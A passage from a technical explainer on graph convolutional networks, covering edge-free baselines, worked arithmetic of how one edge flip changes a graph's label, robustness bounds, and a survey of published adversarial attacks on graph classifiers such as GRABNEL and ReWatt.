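| DGCNN | 76.6 | 72.9 | 38.9 | 76.4 |
| DiffPool | 75.0 | 73.7 | 59.5 | 76.9 |
| GIN | 75.3 | 73.3 | 59.6 | 80.0 |

The closest model to a plain GCN that Errica and colleagues tested is DGCNN, which has similar convolutions but sorts the nodes before its final layers. They also tested DiffPool, which learns to merge nodes into clusters. None of the five GNNs they tested beat the baseline on the three protein datasets. Results on D&D and PROTEINS varied by about three to five points between test sets, so the baseline's small lead there may be due to chance.

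On NCI1, the edges clearly helped. A baseline with 10,000 hidden units could fit only about 67% of the training data, while GIN could fit nearly all of it. Atom counts were evidently not enough to separate the active molecules from the inactive ones.

A GNN might fail to beat the baseline because the edges contain nothing useful, or because the network uses them badly. Bechler-Speicher, Amos and colleagues (2023), in *Graph Neural Networks Use Graphs When They Shouldn't*, investigated this with a network that has separate weights for a node and its neighbours:

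h_v′ = σ(W₁ h_v + W₂ Σ h_u + c), summed over the neighbours u of v,

where c is a constant vector. Setting W₂ to zero removes the edges from the calculation. Any solution that the network can learn without edges is therefore also available when it has them. Yet it scored lower with edges on ENZYMES (58.2%, against 64.2% without) and D&D (72.5% against 77.5%). On PROTEINS the difference was within the error (73.1% against 74.1%), and on NCI1 the edges again helped (76.5% against 72.8%). Bechler-Speicher and colleagues point out that a GCN doesn't even have the option of dropping the edges, because it applies the same weights to a node and its neighbours.

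They also built a task in which the correct label depends only on the sum of the node features. They trained the network on graphs where every node had five neighbours. It classified every test graph correctly when all nodes had 10 or 15 neighbours, but only 75.9% of star graphs, in which one central node is joined to all the others.

Their theory explains the drop for a network with one layer, no activation function and a sum readout. Its score is

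w₁ · Σ x_v + w₂ · Σ d_v x_v,

so the edges matter only through the degrees d_v. If every training node has degree r, the second sum is just r times the first, and the training data can't show which one determines the label. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues proved that when the classes are linearly separable, training by gradient descent settles on w₂ = r w₁. A node of degree d then counts in proportion to 1 + rd. With r = 5, the centre of a 20-node star has weight 96 and each outer node has weight 6, so the centre counts as much as 16 outer nodes. The classifier makes mistakes on such graphs because of their edges alone, without any attacker.

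Real edges may still be informative. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues added edges between low-degree nodes, which makes the degrees more equal, and marked those edges as artificial. Accuracy on PROTEINS rose from 73.1% to 75.5%, slightly above the 74.1% without edges, though the differences are about as large as the variation between runs.

Even untrained convolutions can be useful. In *On Graph Classification Networks, Datasets and Baselines*, Luzhnica, Day and Liò (2019) fixed a GCN's weights at random values and trained only the classifier that followed. This model, and another that used no edges, outperformed most earlier graph classifiers, so much of the accuracy reported for more complicated models may come from their simplest parts.

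Later work tested this on more datasets. von Moos, Alain and Rieck (2026), in *Measuring Structure in Graph Benchmark Datasets Using Graph Invariants*, replaced the neural network with XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. They gave it three kinds of input:

- the sum of the node features
- the same sum after several rounds of adding up neighbours, with nothing to train
- graph invariants, which are numbers that describe the structure of the whole graph.

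The Wiener index, the sum of the shortest distances between all pairs of nodes, is an example of an invariant. It is 10 for a chain of four carbons and 9 for a star of four.

Combining neighbour sums with invariants was not significantly worse than the best published method on any of three benchmark collections, one of which contains the small datasets above. On BACE, a set of molecules, the plain sum of features did as well as the full combination. But across the 26 datasets, adding invariants often improved accuracy, so structure matters for many tasks, though a simple summary of it can be enough.

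von Moos and colleagues also give a reason not to read too much into Xu and colleagues' proofs. They used 400 pairs of graphs that the colouring procedure can't tell apart. Four invariants distinguished 292 of the pairs, as many as their full set did, yet the full set predicted labels better. The ability to distinguish graphs was a poor guide to accuracy, and a GCN's limits in this respect need not make it a poor classifier.

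Edge flips can't change the label given by a classifier that doesn't use edges. In Errica and colleagues' tests, such a classifier was no less accurate than the GNNs on D&D, PROTEINS or ENZYMES, so using a vulnerable GNN on those datasets adds risk without a measured benefit. On NCI1, ignoring the edges would lower accuracy by about ten points compared with GIN.

### Where GCNs stand now

A plain GCN is no longer competitive on larger benchmarks, but an enhanced one often is. Luo and colleagues call their version GCN+. These are their results for five of the classification datasets, in percent:

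| Dataset | One graph is | Measure | GCN | GCN+ | Best in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ogbg-molhiv | a molecule | AUROC | 76.1 | 80.1 | 80.4 |
| Peptides-func | a peptide | average precision | 68.6 | 72.6 | 72.6 |
| ogbg-ppa | a network of proteins | accuracy | 68.4 | 80.8 | 82.6 |
| MalNet-Tiny | the function calls in a program | accuracy | 81.0 | 93.5 | 94.6 |
| CIFAR10 | an image cut into patches | accuracy | 55.7 | 69.8 | 77.2 |

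AUROC is the chance that the model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, and average precision also measures ranking. The last column leaves out models trained on additional datasets.

The gap between GCN and GCN+ probably overstates the effect of the added components, because Luo and colleagues took the plain GCN's scores from earlier papers but tuned GCN+ themselves. Removing one component at a time is a fairer test, and this often reduced performance substantially. Accuracy fell from 80.8% to 29.9% on ogbg-ppa without edge features, and from 69.8% to 58.2% on CIFAR10 without residual connections.

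Newer comparisons are mixed. *GraphBench* (Stoll, Qian and colleagues, 2025) includes tasks where the answer is a number instead of a class. One is to predict the size of the largest set of nodes with no edge between any two of them. The graphs have no node features, so the edges are essential. On the smaller graphs from one family, GCN+ was off by 0.024 on average, GIN by 0.49 and a network that doesn't use edges by 0.92. Another task is to predict the efficiency of an electronic circuit. For circuits with ten components, GCN+ had a relative squared error of 0.53, where always predicting the average would give 1. A graph transformer, in which nodes can exchange information without being neighbours, had an error of 0.37.

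Plain GCNs also perform worse than newer designs on small datasets. *Towards Understanding and Avoiding Limitations of Convolutions on Graphs* (2026) compares models on MUTAG, PROTEINS, NCI1 and two other sets of molecules. Three newer networks did significantly better than the GCN on many of these datasets. On NCI1, though, the best result came from an older method that counts the colours from the Weisfeiler–Lehman procedure.

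The added components can also change how edge flips affect the network. On molecules and peptides, GCN+ has extra node features that give the probability that a random walk from each node returns to it after a given number of steps. These features depend on A, so flipping an edge changes the input features as well as the matrix S that mixes them.

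## Why can one edge change the label?

In the four-node example, nodes 1 and 2 have the feature 1, nodes 3 and 4 have the feature −1, and the edges are 1–2 and 3–4. The readout is 0.5, which exceeds 0.4, so the label is A. Adding the edge 2–3 lowers the readout to 0.316, which changes the label to B.

### The arithmetic of one flip

The new edge turns the graph into a chain, 1–2–3–4. The rows of A + I for nodes 2 and 3 now sum to 3, while those for nodes 1 and 4 still sum to 2. In S, nodes 1 and 4 therefore keep a weight of 1/2 on themselves. Nodes 2 and 3 have a weight of 1/3 on themselves and on each other, and the two old edges have a weight of 1/√6, or about 0.408.

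In the first layer, node 1 gets 0.5 × 1 + 0.408 × 1 = 0.908. Node 2 gets 0.408 × 1 + 0.333 × 1 + 0.333 × (−1) = 0.408.

| | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 | Node 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First layer, after mixing | 0.908 | 0.408 | −0.408 | −0.908 | 0 |
| First layer, after ReLU | 0.908 | 0.408 | 0 | 0 | 0.329 |
| Second layer, after mixing | 0.621 | 0.507 | 0.136 | 0 | 0.316 |

The second ReLU changes nothing, so the readout is 0.316 and the margin falls from 0.1 to −0.084. Most of this drop comes from the first layer. Mixing pulls the positive and negative values towards each other by equal amounts, which leaves their mean at 0. The ReLU then sets the negative values to 0, and the positive values that remain are smaller than before.

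Four nodes have six pairs, so there are six possible single flips. Four of them add an edge between the positive pair and the negative pair, and by symmetry each gives 0.316. The other two remove an existing edge and leave the readout at 0.5. With a threshold of 0.3 instead of 0.4, the label would survive every single flip, but not every combination of two:

| Flips | Readout | Label at 0.4 | Label at 0.3 |
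|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | A | A |
| Remove 1–2, 3–4 or both | 0.5 | A | A |
| Add 2–3 | 0.316 | B | A |
| Add 2–3, remove 3–4 | 0.302 | B | A |
| Add 2–3, remove 1–2 | 0.271 | B | B |
| Add 2–3 and 1–4 | 0.167 | B | B |

Adding both edges 2–3 and 1–4 makes a ring in which every weight is 1/3. Nodes 1 and 2 have 1/3 after the first layer and 2/9 after the second. Nodes 3 and 4 end with 1/9, so the mean over the four nodes is 1/6.

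The effects of flips aren't additive. Removing 1–2 has no effect on its own, but it makes the added edge 2–3 more harmful, because node 2 then has one neighbour fewer to outweigh node 3. An attacker who ranked flips by their separate effects would overlook the removal of 1–2.

### How far one neighbour moves an average

The mechanism is easiest to see with P, the plain average. Let k be the number of vectors that a node averages, counting its own, so k is its degree plus one. If their average is m, their sum is km. A new neighbour with the value x makes the average (km + x)/(k + 1), which is a change of

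(x − m)/(k + 1).

Removing a neighbour with the value x changes the average by

(m − x)/(k − 1).

For node 2, k = 2, m = 1 and x = −1, so the new edge moves its average by −2/3. The same neighbour would move the average of a node with 19 neighbours by only −2/21, or about −0.1. A flip therefore has the largest effect on a node with few neighbours when the other node is very different from them.

Removing a neighbour exactly undoes the effect of adding it, so neither kind of flip is stronger in itself. But a node can only lose the neighbours it already has, which in a citation network tend to resemble it, while it can gain any other node in the graph as a neighbour.

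Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) measured this difference on node classification in *Understanding Structural Vulnerability in Graph Convolutional Networks*. They trained a two-layer GCN, then tried every possible flip of one edge at each paper in the largest connected part of Cora and Citeseer. Adding an edge could change the predicted class of 79.6% of the papers in Cora and 84.7% in Citeseer. Deleting an edge could do so for only 14.3% and 13.8%. Allowing both kinds of flip didn't raise the total, so every paper that a deletion could affect was also vulnerable to an addition. One vulnerable paper in Cora had degree 12, and every paper within two steps of it belonged to the same class as it did.

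Part of the gap arises because there are far more edges to add than to delete. The connected part of Cora has 2,485 papers and 5,069 edges, so a typical paper has about four edges that can be deleted and nearly 2,500 that can be added. These percentages don't apply to classifying whole graphs, where the readout pools the attacked node's vector with all the others.

### The breakdown point

Chen and colleagues explain their result with the breakdown point, a measure from statistics. *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (2021) defines it as the smallest fraction of inputs that an attacker must control to move the output arbitrarily far. In Chen and colleagues' version, the attacker adds j vectors to the k that a node already averages, and so controls a fraction j/(k + j) of the total.

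One added vector can move an average arbitrarily far if its values are extreme enough, so the average has a breakdown point of 1/(k + 1), the lowest possible. The weighted average in a GCN has the same breakdown point because all its weights are positive. The median has a breakdown point of 1/2, the highest possible, because the attacker must add as many vectors as there were originally. If node 2 took the median of 1, 1 and −1, its value would still be 1. *Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation* (Geisler, Zügner and Günnemann, 2020) introduces a trainable replacement for the average that also has a breakdown point of 1/2.

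The argument assumes that an added neighbour can have any value. But an attacker who flips edges can only connect existing nodes, whose values are limited. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that no real node has an infinite value, but argue that a node with a sufficiently different value does enough damage. Their experiment supports this for citation networks.

The breakdown point is also a poor guide to which nodes are vulnerable. It falls as the degree rises, which would make well-connected nodes the most fragile, but by the formula above, one new neighbour changes their averages least. The breakdown point is more useful for comparing ways of combining neighbours.

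### How far a flip reaches

Suppose an attacker flips the edge between nodes u and v. Under P, each node's average depends only on its neighbours, so the flip changes only the vectors of u and v in the first layer. The second layer passes the change to their neighbours. After L layers, it can reach nodes up to L − 1 steps from u or v.

Under S, the effect of flipping u–v can reach one step farther. The weight between u and a neighbour w, 1/√(k_u k_w), depends on u's degree, so the flip changes the weight on every other edge at u. In the chain, node 1 keeps the same features and neighbours, but its value after the first layer falls from 1 to 0.908. Under P, that value would stay at 1, but the final readout would be 0.306, so the label would still change.

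In a ring of 27 nodes, the median size in NCI1, adding an edge between two distant nodes can change this many vectors:

| | After one layer | After two layers |
|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 6 |
| S | 6 | 10 |

The reweighting is strongest at nodes with low degree. Adding an edge at u multiplies the weights on u's existing edges by √(k_u/(k_u + 1)), which reduces them by 18% if u had one neighbour and by 2.4% if it had 19. Because of this reweighting, flipping an edge can have an effect even between nodes with identical features. For example, if every node in ethanol has the feature 1, removing one bond changes the values under S from 0.91, 1.15 and 0.91 to 1 at all three nodes.

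In *Interpretable Stability Bounds for Spectral Graph Filters*, Kenlay, Thanou and Dong (2021) separated these effects for the normalised Laplacian, which has no self-loops. The total change in a node's row is the sum of three parts: the weights of the deleted edges, the weights of the added edges, and the changes in weight on the edges that remain. The third part is zero if no degree changes.

A perturbation that keeps every node's degree the same can still change the readout. Replacing edges 1–2 and 3–4 with 1–3 and 2–4 takes four flips and leaves every node in the example with degree 1. Each node then averages a 1 with a −1, and the readout falls to 0.

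### What the readout does with the change

A mean readout dilutes a local change. If a flip changes r node vectors by at most c each, the mean over n nodes changes by at most rc/n. For example, a 40-node graph made of ten separate copies of the four-node graph also has a readout of 0.5. Adding edge 2–3 to one copy lowers the readout by 0.018, instead of the 0.184 in the original graph, and the label stays A. Adding the same edge to six copies lowers the readout to 0.39, and the label becomes B.

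Small graphs are therefore the most vulnerable when the budget is a fixed number of flips. Setting the budget as a percentage of the edges mostly removes this difference. The attack above takes one flip in a graph with two edges and six flips in a graph with twenty.

Dilution also affects which nodes are worth attacking. A flip barely changes the average of a hub, a node with many neighbours, but the next layer passes that small change to every neighbour. For example, suppose a graph contains a star, made up of a hub and 19 outer nodes joined to it, all with the feature 1, and a separate connected pair of nodes with the feature −1. With P and the same two-layer network, the readout is 0.909.

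- Joining the hub to the negative pair moves the hub's first-layer value by only 0.095, but lowers the readout by 0.030.
- Joining an outer node to the pair moves that node's first-layer value by 0.667, but lowers the readout by only 0.022.

With S, the two drops are closer, at 0.026 and 0.023. Low-degree nodes are easier targets in node classification, but in graph classification, flipping an edge at a hub can do as much damage or more, even though the hub itself hardly changes.

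A flip has a different effect with other readouts. In the four-node graph, it lowers the maximum from 1 to 0.621, about twice the drop in the mean. In the graph made of ten copies, one flip wouldn't change the maximum, because nodes in the other nine copies still have the value 1. With attention, a change at a node with weight 0.6 contributes 0.6 of its size to the readout, however many nodes the graph has.

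*Enhancing Graph Classification Robustness with Singular Pooling* (Ennadir, Abbahaddou et al., 2025) compares three readouts by proving upper bounds on how far the readout of an L-layer GCN moves when an attacker changes the node features. The proof doesn't cover edge flips. All the bounds depend on the size of the change, the norms of the weight matrices (how much each matrix can enlarge a vector) and, for each node u, the total weight ŵ_u of all walks of L − 1 steps that start at u. This weight tends to be large at hubs.

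| Readout | Factor in the bound |
|---|---|
| Sum | the sum of ŵ_u over all nodes |
| Mean | the same sum, divided by n |
| Maximum | the largest ŵ_u, times √min(n, d) for vectors of length d |

Ennadir and colleagues infer that the mean is more robust than the sum, especially in large graphs. This is true of how far the readout moves, but not necessarily of the label. If the two readouts share the same weights and the output layer has no bias terms, they always give the same label. Separately trained networks can differ, and the mean is sometimes less robust, contrary to what the bound suggests. Under a gradient-based attack on edges in PROTEINS, Ennadir and colleagues' GCN kept 45.8% accuracy with the sum and 34.2% with the mean.

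### Random flips and chosen flips

A classifier can withstand almost every flip and still be vulnerable to an attacker. The graph made of a star and a pair has 22 nodes and 231 possible flips. If the threshold is 0.88, the label changes only when an edge joins the hub to one of the two negative nodes. A random flip therefore has a less than 1% chance of changing the label, but an attacker who tries all 231 will find one that does.

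Random flips are the better model for measurement errors that are independent of the classifier, while chosen flips are right for modeling an adversary or for anyone who needs a guarantee.

Kenlay and colleagues compared a gradient-based attack with random edge additions, deletions and rewirings on synthetic graphs with 100 nodes, changing 10% of the edges. They measured the output of a fixed filter that smooths values along edges, not the labels of a trained classifier. The attack changed the output more than the random changes did. On graphs with a few hubs and many sparsely connected nodes, the attack mostly changed edges at low-degree nodes. On graphs where every node had degree 3, it added edges close to one another.

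Trained graph classifiers can show a similar gap. On PROTEINS, with up to 30% of the edges changed, the accuracy of Ennadir and colleagues' GCN with a mean readout fell from 70.8% to 65.7% under random flips and to 34.2% under the gradient-based attack. On NCI1, the accuracies under the two attacks were much closer. Even the figure for random flips is somewhat pessimistic, because Ennadir and colleagues tried several random perturbations and kept the most harmful.

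Some theoretical work does not clearly separate average-case from worst-case robustness. *Bounding the Expected Robustness of Graph Neural Networks* (Abbahaddou, Ennadir and colleagues, 2024) defines a model's vulnerability as the probability that its output moves by more than a set amount when the input changes within a budget. The paper states that a low value implies worst-case robustness. This is false if the probability is the share of randomly sampled perturbations that succeed, which is how the paper estimates it in practice. In the star example, that share is under 1%, yet a successful attack exists. The paper's theoretical bounds do cover the worst case, because the main step in deriving them limits the effect of every perturbation within the budget.

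### Bounds on the change

For a GCN with L layers, Kenlay, Thanou and Dong (2020), in *On the Stability of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks under Edge Rewiring*, proved a bound of this kind. Let H be the matrix of node vectors after the last layer, and let H′ and S′ be the matrices for the altered graph. Then

‖H′ − H‖_F ≤ L · ‖X‖_F · ‖S′ − S‖₂ · ∏ ‖W‖₂.

The terms are:

- ‖M‖_F, the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M
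- ‖M‖₂, the largest factor by which M can lengthen a vector
- ∏ ‖W‖₂, the product of that factor over the weight matrices of the L layers.

The proof tracks the difference between the two graphs through the network. Each layer adds a new difference because it uses S′ instead of S, and this gives the factor L. Differences from earlier layers can grow only through the weight matrices, because S has norm 1 and a ReLU never moves two numbers farther apart.

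The bound is loose in the four-node example, where L = 2, ‖X‖_F = 2, both weights are 1, and adding edge 2–3 gives ‖S′ − S‖₂ = 0.516. The node vectors can therefore move by at most 2.07, and they move by 0.64. The mean over n nodes can move by at most 1/√n times the node bound, or 1.03. It moves by 0.184, so the bound on the mean is more than five times too large. Since the margin is only 0.1, this bound would have to be more than ten times smaller to guarantee that the label stays the same.

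To connect the bound to the graph's structure, Kenlay and colleagues considered rewirings that remove two edges and add two others without changing any degree, as in the swap to 1–3 and 2–4 above. For these, they showed that

‖S′ − S‖₂ ≤ max over u of 2R_u / √((d_u + 1)(δ_u + 1)),

where R_u is the number of rewirings at node u, d_u is its degree, and δ_u is the lowest degree among the neighbours it gains or loses. One rewiring among nodes of degree 1 gives a bound of 1, which is exactly the true value for the swap in the example. Among nodes of degree 9 it gives 0.2. The bound is small when an attacker spreads the changes across the graph and makes them between well-connected nodes.

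They suspected that the full bound would be loose in practice. In the 2021 paper, Kenlay and colleagues extended the structural part to general additions and deletions and measured how loose it was. It was tightest for rewirings and performed poorly on graphs with a few large hubs. Of its three parts, the term for changed weights on the remaining edges was the loosest.

The general version also requires that no node's degree doubles. Adding edge 2–3 raises the degree of node 2 from 1 to 2, so the theorem doesn't cover even this single flip. Nor does it cover any other edge added to an atom with only one bond in its graph.

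Abbahaddou and colleagues (2024) also have a theorem for structural attacks, which Abbahaddou (2025), in *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning*, a doctoral thesis, repeats. It limits the probability that the output moves by more than σ to

∏ ‖W‖₂ · ‖X‖₂ · ε · (1 + L ∏ ‖W‖₂) / σ,

where ε limits the change in the normalised adjacency matrix. The proof assumes that nearly all the weight matrices have norms of at least 1. It then turns a limit on the distance into a limit on the probability with Markov's inequality, which makes the result looser still. In the four-node example, with ε = 0.516, the formula gives 3.1/σ. A probability can't exceed 1 anyway, so the theorem gives information only about movements larger than 3.1, nearly five times the movement that the added edge causes.

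## How well do attacks on graph classifiers work?

Attacks on trained graph classifiers often succeed, but success rates range from about 2% to 100%, depending on the attack, the dataset, the classifier and the number of changes allowed. Most tests used networks other than a two-layer GCN with a mean readout. In many tests, changing the graph may have changed its correct label, in which case the prediction should have changed too.

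### A task with a known answer

Dai and colleagues avoided this problem with their component-counting task, where they could check the correct answer and reject any flip that changed it. They generated 15,000 random graphs, 5,000 each with one, two and three connected components (separate pieces).

The classifier was structure2vec, not a GCN. It also uses message passing, but it adds up the neighbours' vectors where a GCN takes a weighted average. They compared four attacks:

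- The random attack flips a random pair of nodes and needs no information about the classifier.
- The gradient attack gives every pair of nodes a weight, which is 1 if they share an edge and 0 if not. It calculates how fast the loss would change with each weight, then adds or removes the edge with the steepest effect. This requires full access to the model.
- The genetic attack starts with 100 altered graphs and keeps those with the highest loss. It combines their flips, moves one end of some flips to another node, and repeats this for 10 rounds. It needs the model's confidence in each label.
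- The reinforcement-learning attack trains a second network to choose flips, with a reward of 1 if the label changes and −1 if it doesn't. The network picks one end of the edge and then the other, so in a graph with 100 nodes it compares about 200 options instead of 4,950 pairs. It needs only the predicted labels.

Wan, Kenlay and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Classification via Bayesian Optimisation*, repeated part of this experiment and allowed one flip per graph to match the original settings. The table gives the classifier's accuracy in Dai and colleagues' test, in percent, with two rounds of message passing:

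| Attack | Access needed | 15–20 nodes | 40–50 nodes | 90–100 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 93.2 | 92.6 | 94.6 |
| Random | none | 78.7 | 73.6 | 74.5 |
| Gradient | full | 69.5 | 73.9 | 72.0 |
| Genetic | confidence | 39.9 | 59.5 | 65.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | labels | 42.9 | 61.0 | 66.1 |

Guessing would score 33%, so on the smallest graphs the two best attacks left the classifier only slightly better than chance. The attacks may have been less effective on larger graphs partly because the search was incomplete. The genetic attack can try up to about 1,000 altered graphs, which is enough to cover the 190 single flips in a 20-node graph but not the 4,950 in a 100-node graph.

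More rounds of message passing did not reliably protect the classifier. Under the reinforcement-learning attack, increasing the rounds from two to five raised accuracy from 42.9% to 91.3% on the smallest graphs but lowered it from 61.0% to 49.5% on graphs with 40–50 nodes.

The reinforcement-learning attack also worked on graphs without testing them on the classifier. After training on other graphs, it lowered the classifier's accuracy on 150 new small graphs from 94.7% to 44.0%, while random flips lowered it to 78.0%. Dai and colleagues concluded that the classifier makes consistent mistakes, which an attacker can learn from one set of graphs and exploit on another.

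Some mistakes on this task are unavoidable because all nodes had the same feature. Under that condition, no message-passing network can tell a ring of six nodes from two separate rings of three, although the first has one component and the second has two. The classifier's high accuracy must therefore depend on regularities in how the random graphs were generated. Wan and colleagues found that successful attacks mostly added edges and often formed rings, which were uncommon in the original graphs. The experiment shows that an accurate classifier can fail after one flip, but the failure rate may be higher than on tasks that message passing can solve.

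The random attack is also stronger than it appears in the table, because Dai and colleagues tried only one random flip per graph. Wan and colleagues allowed up to 400 tries on the smallest graphs and found random search to be a very strong baseline. That many random tries would cover at least 88% of the possible flips in a 20-node graph, so an attacker with a budget of one flip barely needs a clever method on small graphs.

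### Why the gradient attack did poorly

Dai and colleagues suggest that pooling weakened the gradient attack. Pooling combines all the node vectors, so a gradient passing back through it spreads to every node. The gradients for most pairs of nodes then look similar, so the attacker can't tell which flip would do the most damage. In their test on node classification, which has no pooling step, the same attack did nearly as well as trying every flip.

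Pooling can't be the whole explanation. A similar attack by Wan and colleagues lowered the accuracy of GIN with a sum readout on PROTEINS from 70.5% to 11.9%. The attack was much less effective against a GCN on the same dataset, leaving accuracy at 50.6%, while other methods lowered it to below 20%. Wan and colleagues point out that a gradient describes the effect of a very small change, while flipping an edge changes its weight from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0.

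In the four-node example, adding edge 2–3 lowers the readout by 0.184, but the gradient predicts a drop of 0.25. The gradient also predicts no change from removing edge 1–2, which lowers the readout only after edge 2–3 has been added.

### Finding flips with few queries

A real attacker may have to pay for each query or may attract attention by sending too many. Wan and colleagues designed the GRABNEL attack for this situation. It needs the classifier's probability for each class, but not its weights, gradients or training data.

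The probabilities are enough to calculate the margin, because the logarithm of the ratio between two classes' probabilities equals the difference between their scores. GRABNEL then searches for the flip that lowers the margin most, using Bayesian optimisation, a method for finding the best input to a function that is expensive to evaluate:

1. Query the classifier on a few copies of the graph, each with one random flip, and record the margins.
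2. Describe each copy by counting its node colours after one round of the Weisfeiler–Lehman procedure. Each colour records a node's type and its neighbours' types.
3. Fit a surrogate model that predicts the margin from these counts. It is a linear regression that also estimates how uncertain each prediction is.
4. Use the surrogate to compare hundreds of other flips without querying the classifier. Choose those with the largest expected improvement on the best result so far, which favours flips that look harmful or whose effect is still uncertain.
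5. Query the classifier on the chosen flips, update the surrogate and repeat.

If no single flip changes the label within the queries set aside for this stage, GRABNEL keeps the most harmful one and looks for a second, which avoids searching through every combination. It stops as soon as the label changes. In the four-node example with a threshold of 0.3, no single flip changes the label. An attacker who tries all six, keeps the flip of edge 2–3 and tries six more will find that adding 1–4 lowers the readout to 0.167. This takes at most 12 queries, whereas trying every single flip and every pair would take 21. The difference grows quickly with the size of the graph.

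Searching one flip at a time can miss combinations that work only together, though GRABNEL can undo earlier flips and sometimes does.

### Results on real graphs

Wan and colleagues tested GRABNEL on a GCN with three convolutions and a maximum readout. IMDB-M contains collaboration networks of actors, COLLAB contains collaboration networks of researchers, and REDDIT-5K contains online discussions. The table gives accuracy in percent, then the share of correct predictions that GRABNEL changed, calculated from the accuracies. The last row is the budget for a graph of average size.

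| | IMDB-M | PROTEINS | COLLAB | REDDIT-5K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 50.5 | 71.7 | 79.7 | 45.2 |
| Random search | 47.4 | 19.5 | 67.0 | 32.8 |
| Genetic | 47.8 | 14.9 | 58.6 | 28.3 |
| Gradient (full access) | 39.3 | 50.6 | 36.7 | not given |
| GRABNEL | 45.2 | 10.8 | 35.4 | 23.7 |
| GRABNEL's success rate | 10% | 85% | 56% | 48% |
| Flips allowed | 5 | 46 | 167 | 18 |

The 85% success rate on PROTEINS is less impressive given the large budget, which was 3% of the square of the number of nodes. That is about 46 flips for an average protein, which has only 73 edges. An attacker who can make that many changes can replace much of the graph, and even random search was nearly as effective as GRABNEL. The budget was smaller relative to the number of edges on IMDB-M and COLLAB (7–8%) and on REDDIT-5K (3%).

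Results with smaller budgets are more informative about fragility. With about five flips for an average protein, GRABNEL lowered the GCN's accuracy to 26.4%. With one or two, it lowered accuracy to 52.6%, changing about a quarter of the correct predictions. A version without the surrogate, which tried random flips one stage at a time, lowered accuracy to 32.1% and 60.5%, respectively. For proteins of the median size, 26 nodes, the smallest budget is less than one flip before rounding, so allowing one or two flips in every protein might have lowered accuracy further.

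The query limit was also generous, at 40 per allowed flip, or about 1,800 for an average protein under the largest budget. GRABNEL needs fewer queries than the reinforcement-learning attack, which has to train on many graphs first, but a service that watches for repeated near-identical inputs could still detect it.

GRABNEL's success rates varied across other classifiers. Against GIN, they were 22% on IMDB-M, 85% on PROTEINS, 29% on COLLAB and 40% on REDDIT-5K. Against Graph U-Net, which discards some nodes in stages and later restores them, they were 25% on IMDB-M and 26% on PROTEINS. The GCN result on PROTEINS therefore doesn't carry over to every network, even with a lenient budget.

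Wan and colleagues also attacked a classifier of handwritten digits. Each graph had about 75 nodes, one for each patch of an image, and the edge weights recorded the distances between patches. The attack swapped the weights of pairs of edges that share a node, instead of flipping edges. The classifier was about 95% accurate before the attack, and GRABNEL changed every prediction it attacked, using an average of 1.8 swaps. The classifier used a different kind of convolution and an attention-based readout, so the result isn't direct evidence about GCNs.

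### A test on fake news

Wan and colleagues' most realistic experiment used rumours on Twitter. Each of 4,746 graphs represented a chain of tweets, retweets and replies, with a node for each tweet and its author. A GCN used the structure of the chain and details of each account, such as its age and number of followers, to predict whether the rumour was true, false or mixed.

GRABNEL wasn't allowed to change existing nodes or edges, because an attacker can't easily change what other people have posted. It could only add new accounts, up to 5% of the number already in the graph, and each could have no more connections than an average existing account. The new accounts had details a recently created bot might plausibly have. The attack made the detector about a third less effective. Random search also did reasonably well, because the chains were usually small enough for it to try most of the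 options.

A false rumour stays false when a bot retweets it, so the correct label clearly doesn't change in this test. This makes the test stronger evidence of a real vulnerability than the PROTEINS result, although the attacker adds nodes as well as edges, which goes beyond a structural perturbation.

### Patterns in the successful flips

Wan and colleagues found that the harmful edge flips in the altered graphs tended to be close together, often sharing a node. When they restricted new edges in PROTEINS to nodes at most two steps apart, the attack worked as well as before. A defender therefore can't rely on forbidding long-distance edges.

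Many flips also changed the graph's communities, groups of nodes with many edges to each other and few to the rest of the graph. On IMDB-M, successful attacks on the GCN tended to merge communities or remove edges inside them. Attacks on GIN tended to do the opposite, so the same flips might not work on both networks.

In the fake-news test, the new accounts connected to accounts on the periphery of the discussion and almost never directly to the original tweet, which is the hub of the graph. In the earlier star example, a new edge at the hub did more damage than one at an outer node, but that example used a mean readout, which adds up small changes across many nodes, while the GCN here takes the maximum. These patterns come from inspecting examples, so they are suggestions about where to look rather than measured effects.

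### Rewiring

Adding or deleting edges changes the number of edges in a graph, which a defender could check. In *Attacking Graph Convolutional Networks via Rewiring*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2019) therefore used an attack, ReWatt, that keeps the number constant. Each rewiring counts as two flips, removing an edge u–v and adding an edge u–w, where w is two steps from u. They trained ReWatt by reinforcement learning, using only the labels that the classifier returned.

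The target was a GCN with three convolutions and a maximum readout. The table gives the percentage of test graphs whose predicted label changed:

| Attack | REDDIT-12K | REDDIT-5K | IMDB-M |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReWatt, 1 rewiring | 14.4 | 9.0 | 23.0 |
| Dai and colleagues' method, 2 flips | 9.5 | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| ReWatt, 3 rewirings | 23.4 | 18.0 | 23.3 |
| Dai and colleagues' method, 6 flips | 21.1 | 18.0 | 3.3 |
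| ReWatt, up to 3% of edges | 38.7 | 27.0 | 23.3 |
| Random rewiring, up to 3% of edges | 21.6 | 16.9 | 1.7 |

With three rewirings, ReWatt's advantage over Dai and colleagues' method nearly disappeared on the Reddit datasets. The REDDIT-5K test set had only about 100 graphs, so a difference of a few percentage points means only a few graphs.

On IMDB-M, one rewiring changed 23% of the labels, while GRABNEL changed 10% of the correct labels with a budget of about five flips. The figures aren't fully comparable, since Ma and colleagues' rewiring figure includes every changed label, even those that were already wrong. But the gap is a reason not to treat any one success rate as a property of GCNs in general, because separately trained GCNs can differ greatly on the same dataset.

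### Attacks that see only the label

Attacks are harder when the classifier returns a label without a probability, because the attacker can't see the margin shrinking. In the four-node example with a threshold of 0.3, the classifier returns the label A after each of the six single flips. Four of the flips lower the readout to 0.316, just above the threshold, but the attacker can't tell them from the two that leave it unchanged.

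Reinforcement learning gets around this by training on many graphs to learn which edge flips tend to work. *A Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attack Against Graph Neural Networks* (Mu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) presents another attack that changes edges to fool graph classifiers when the attacker sees only the predicted label. Hiding the probabilities therefore makes an attack harder but doesn't rule it out.

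### Injecting nodes with a single query

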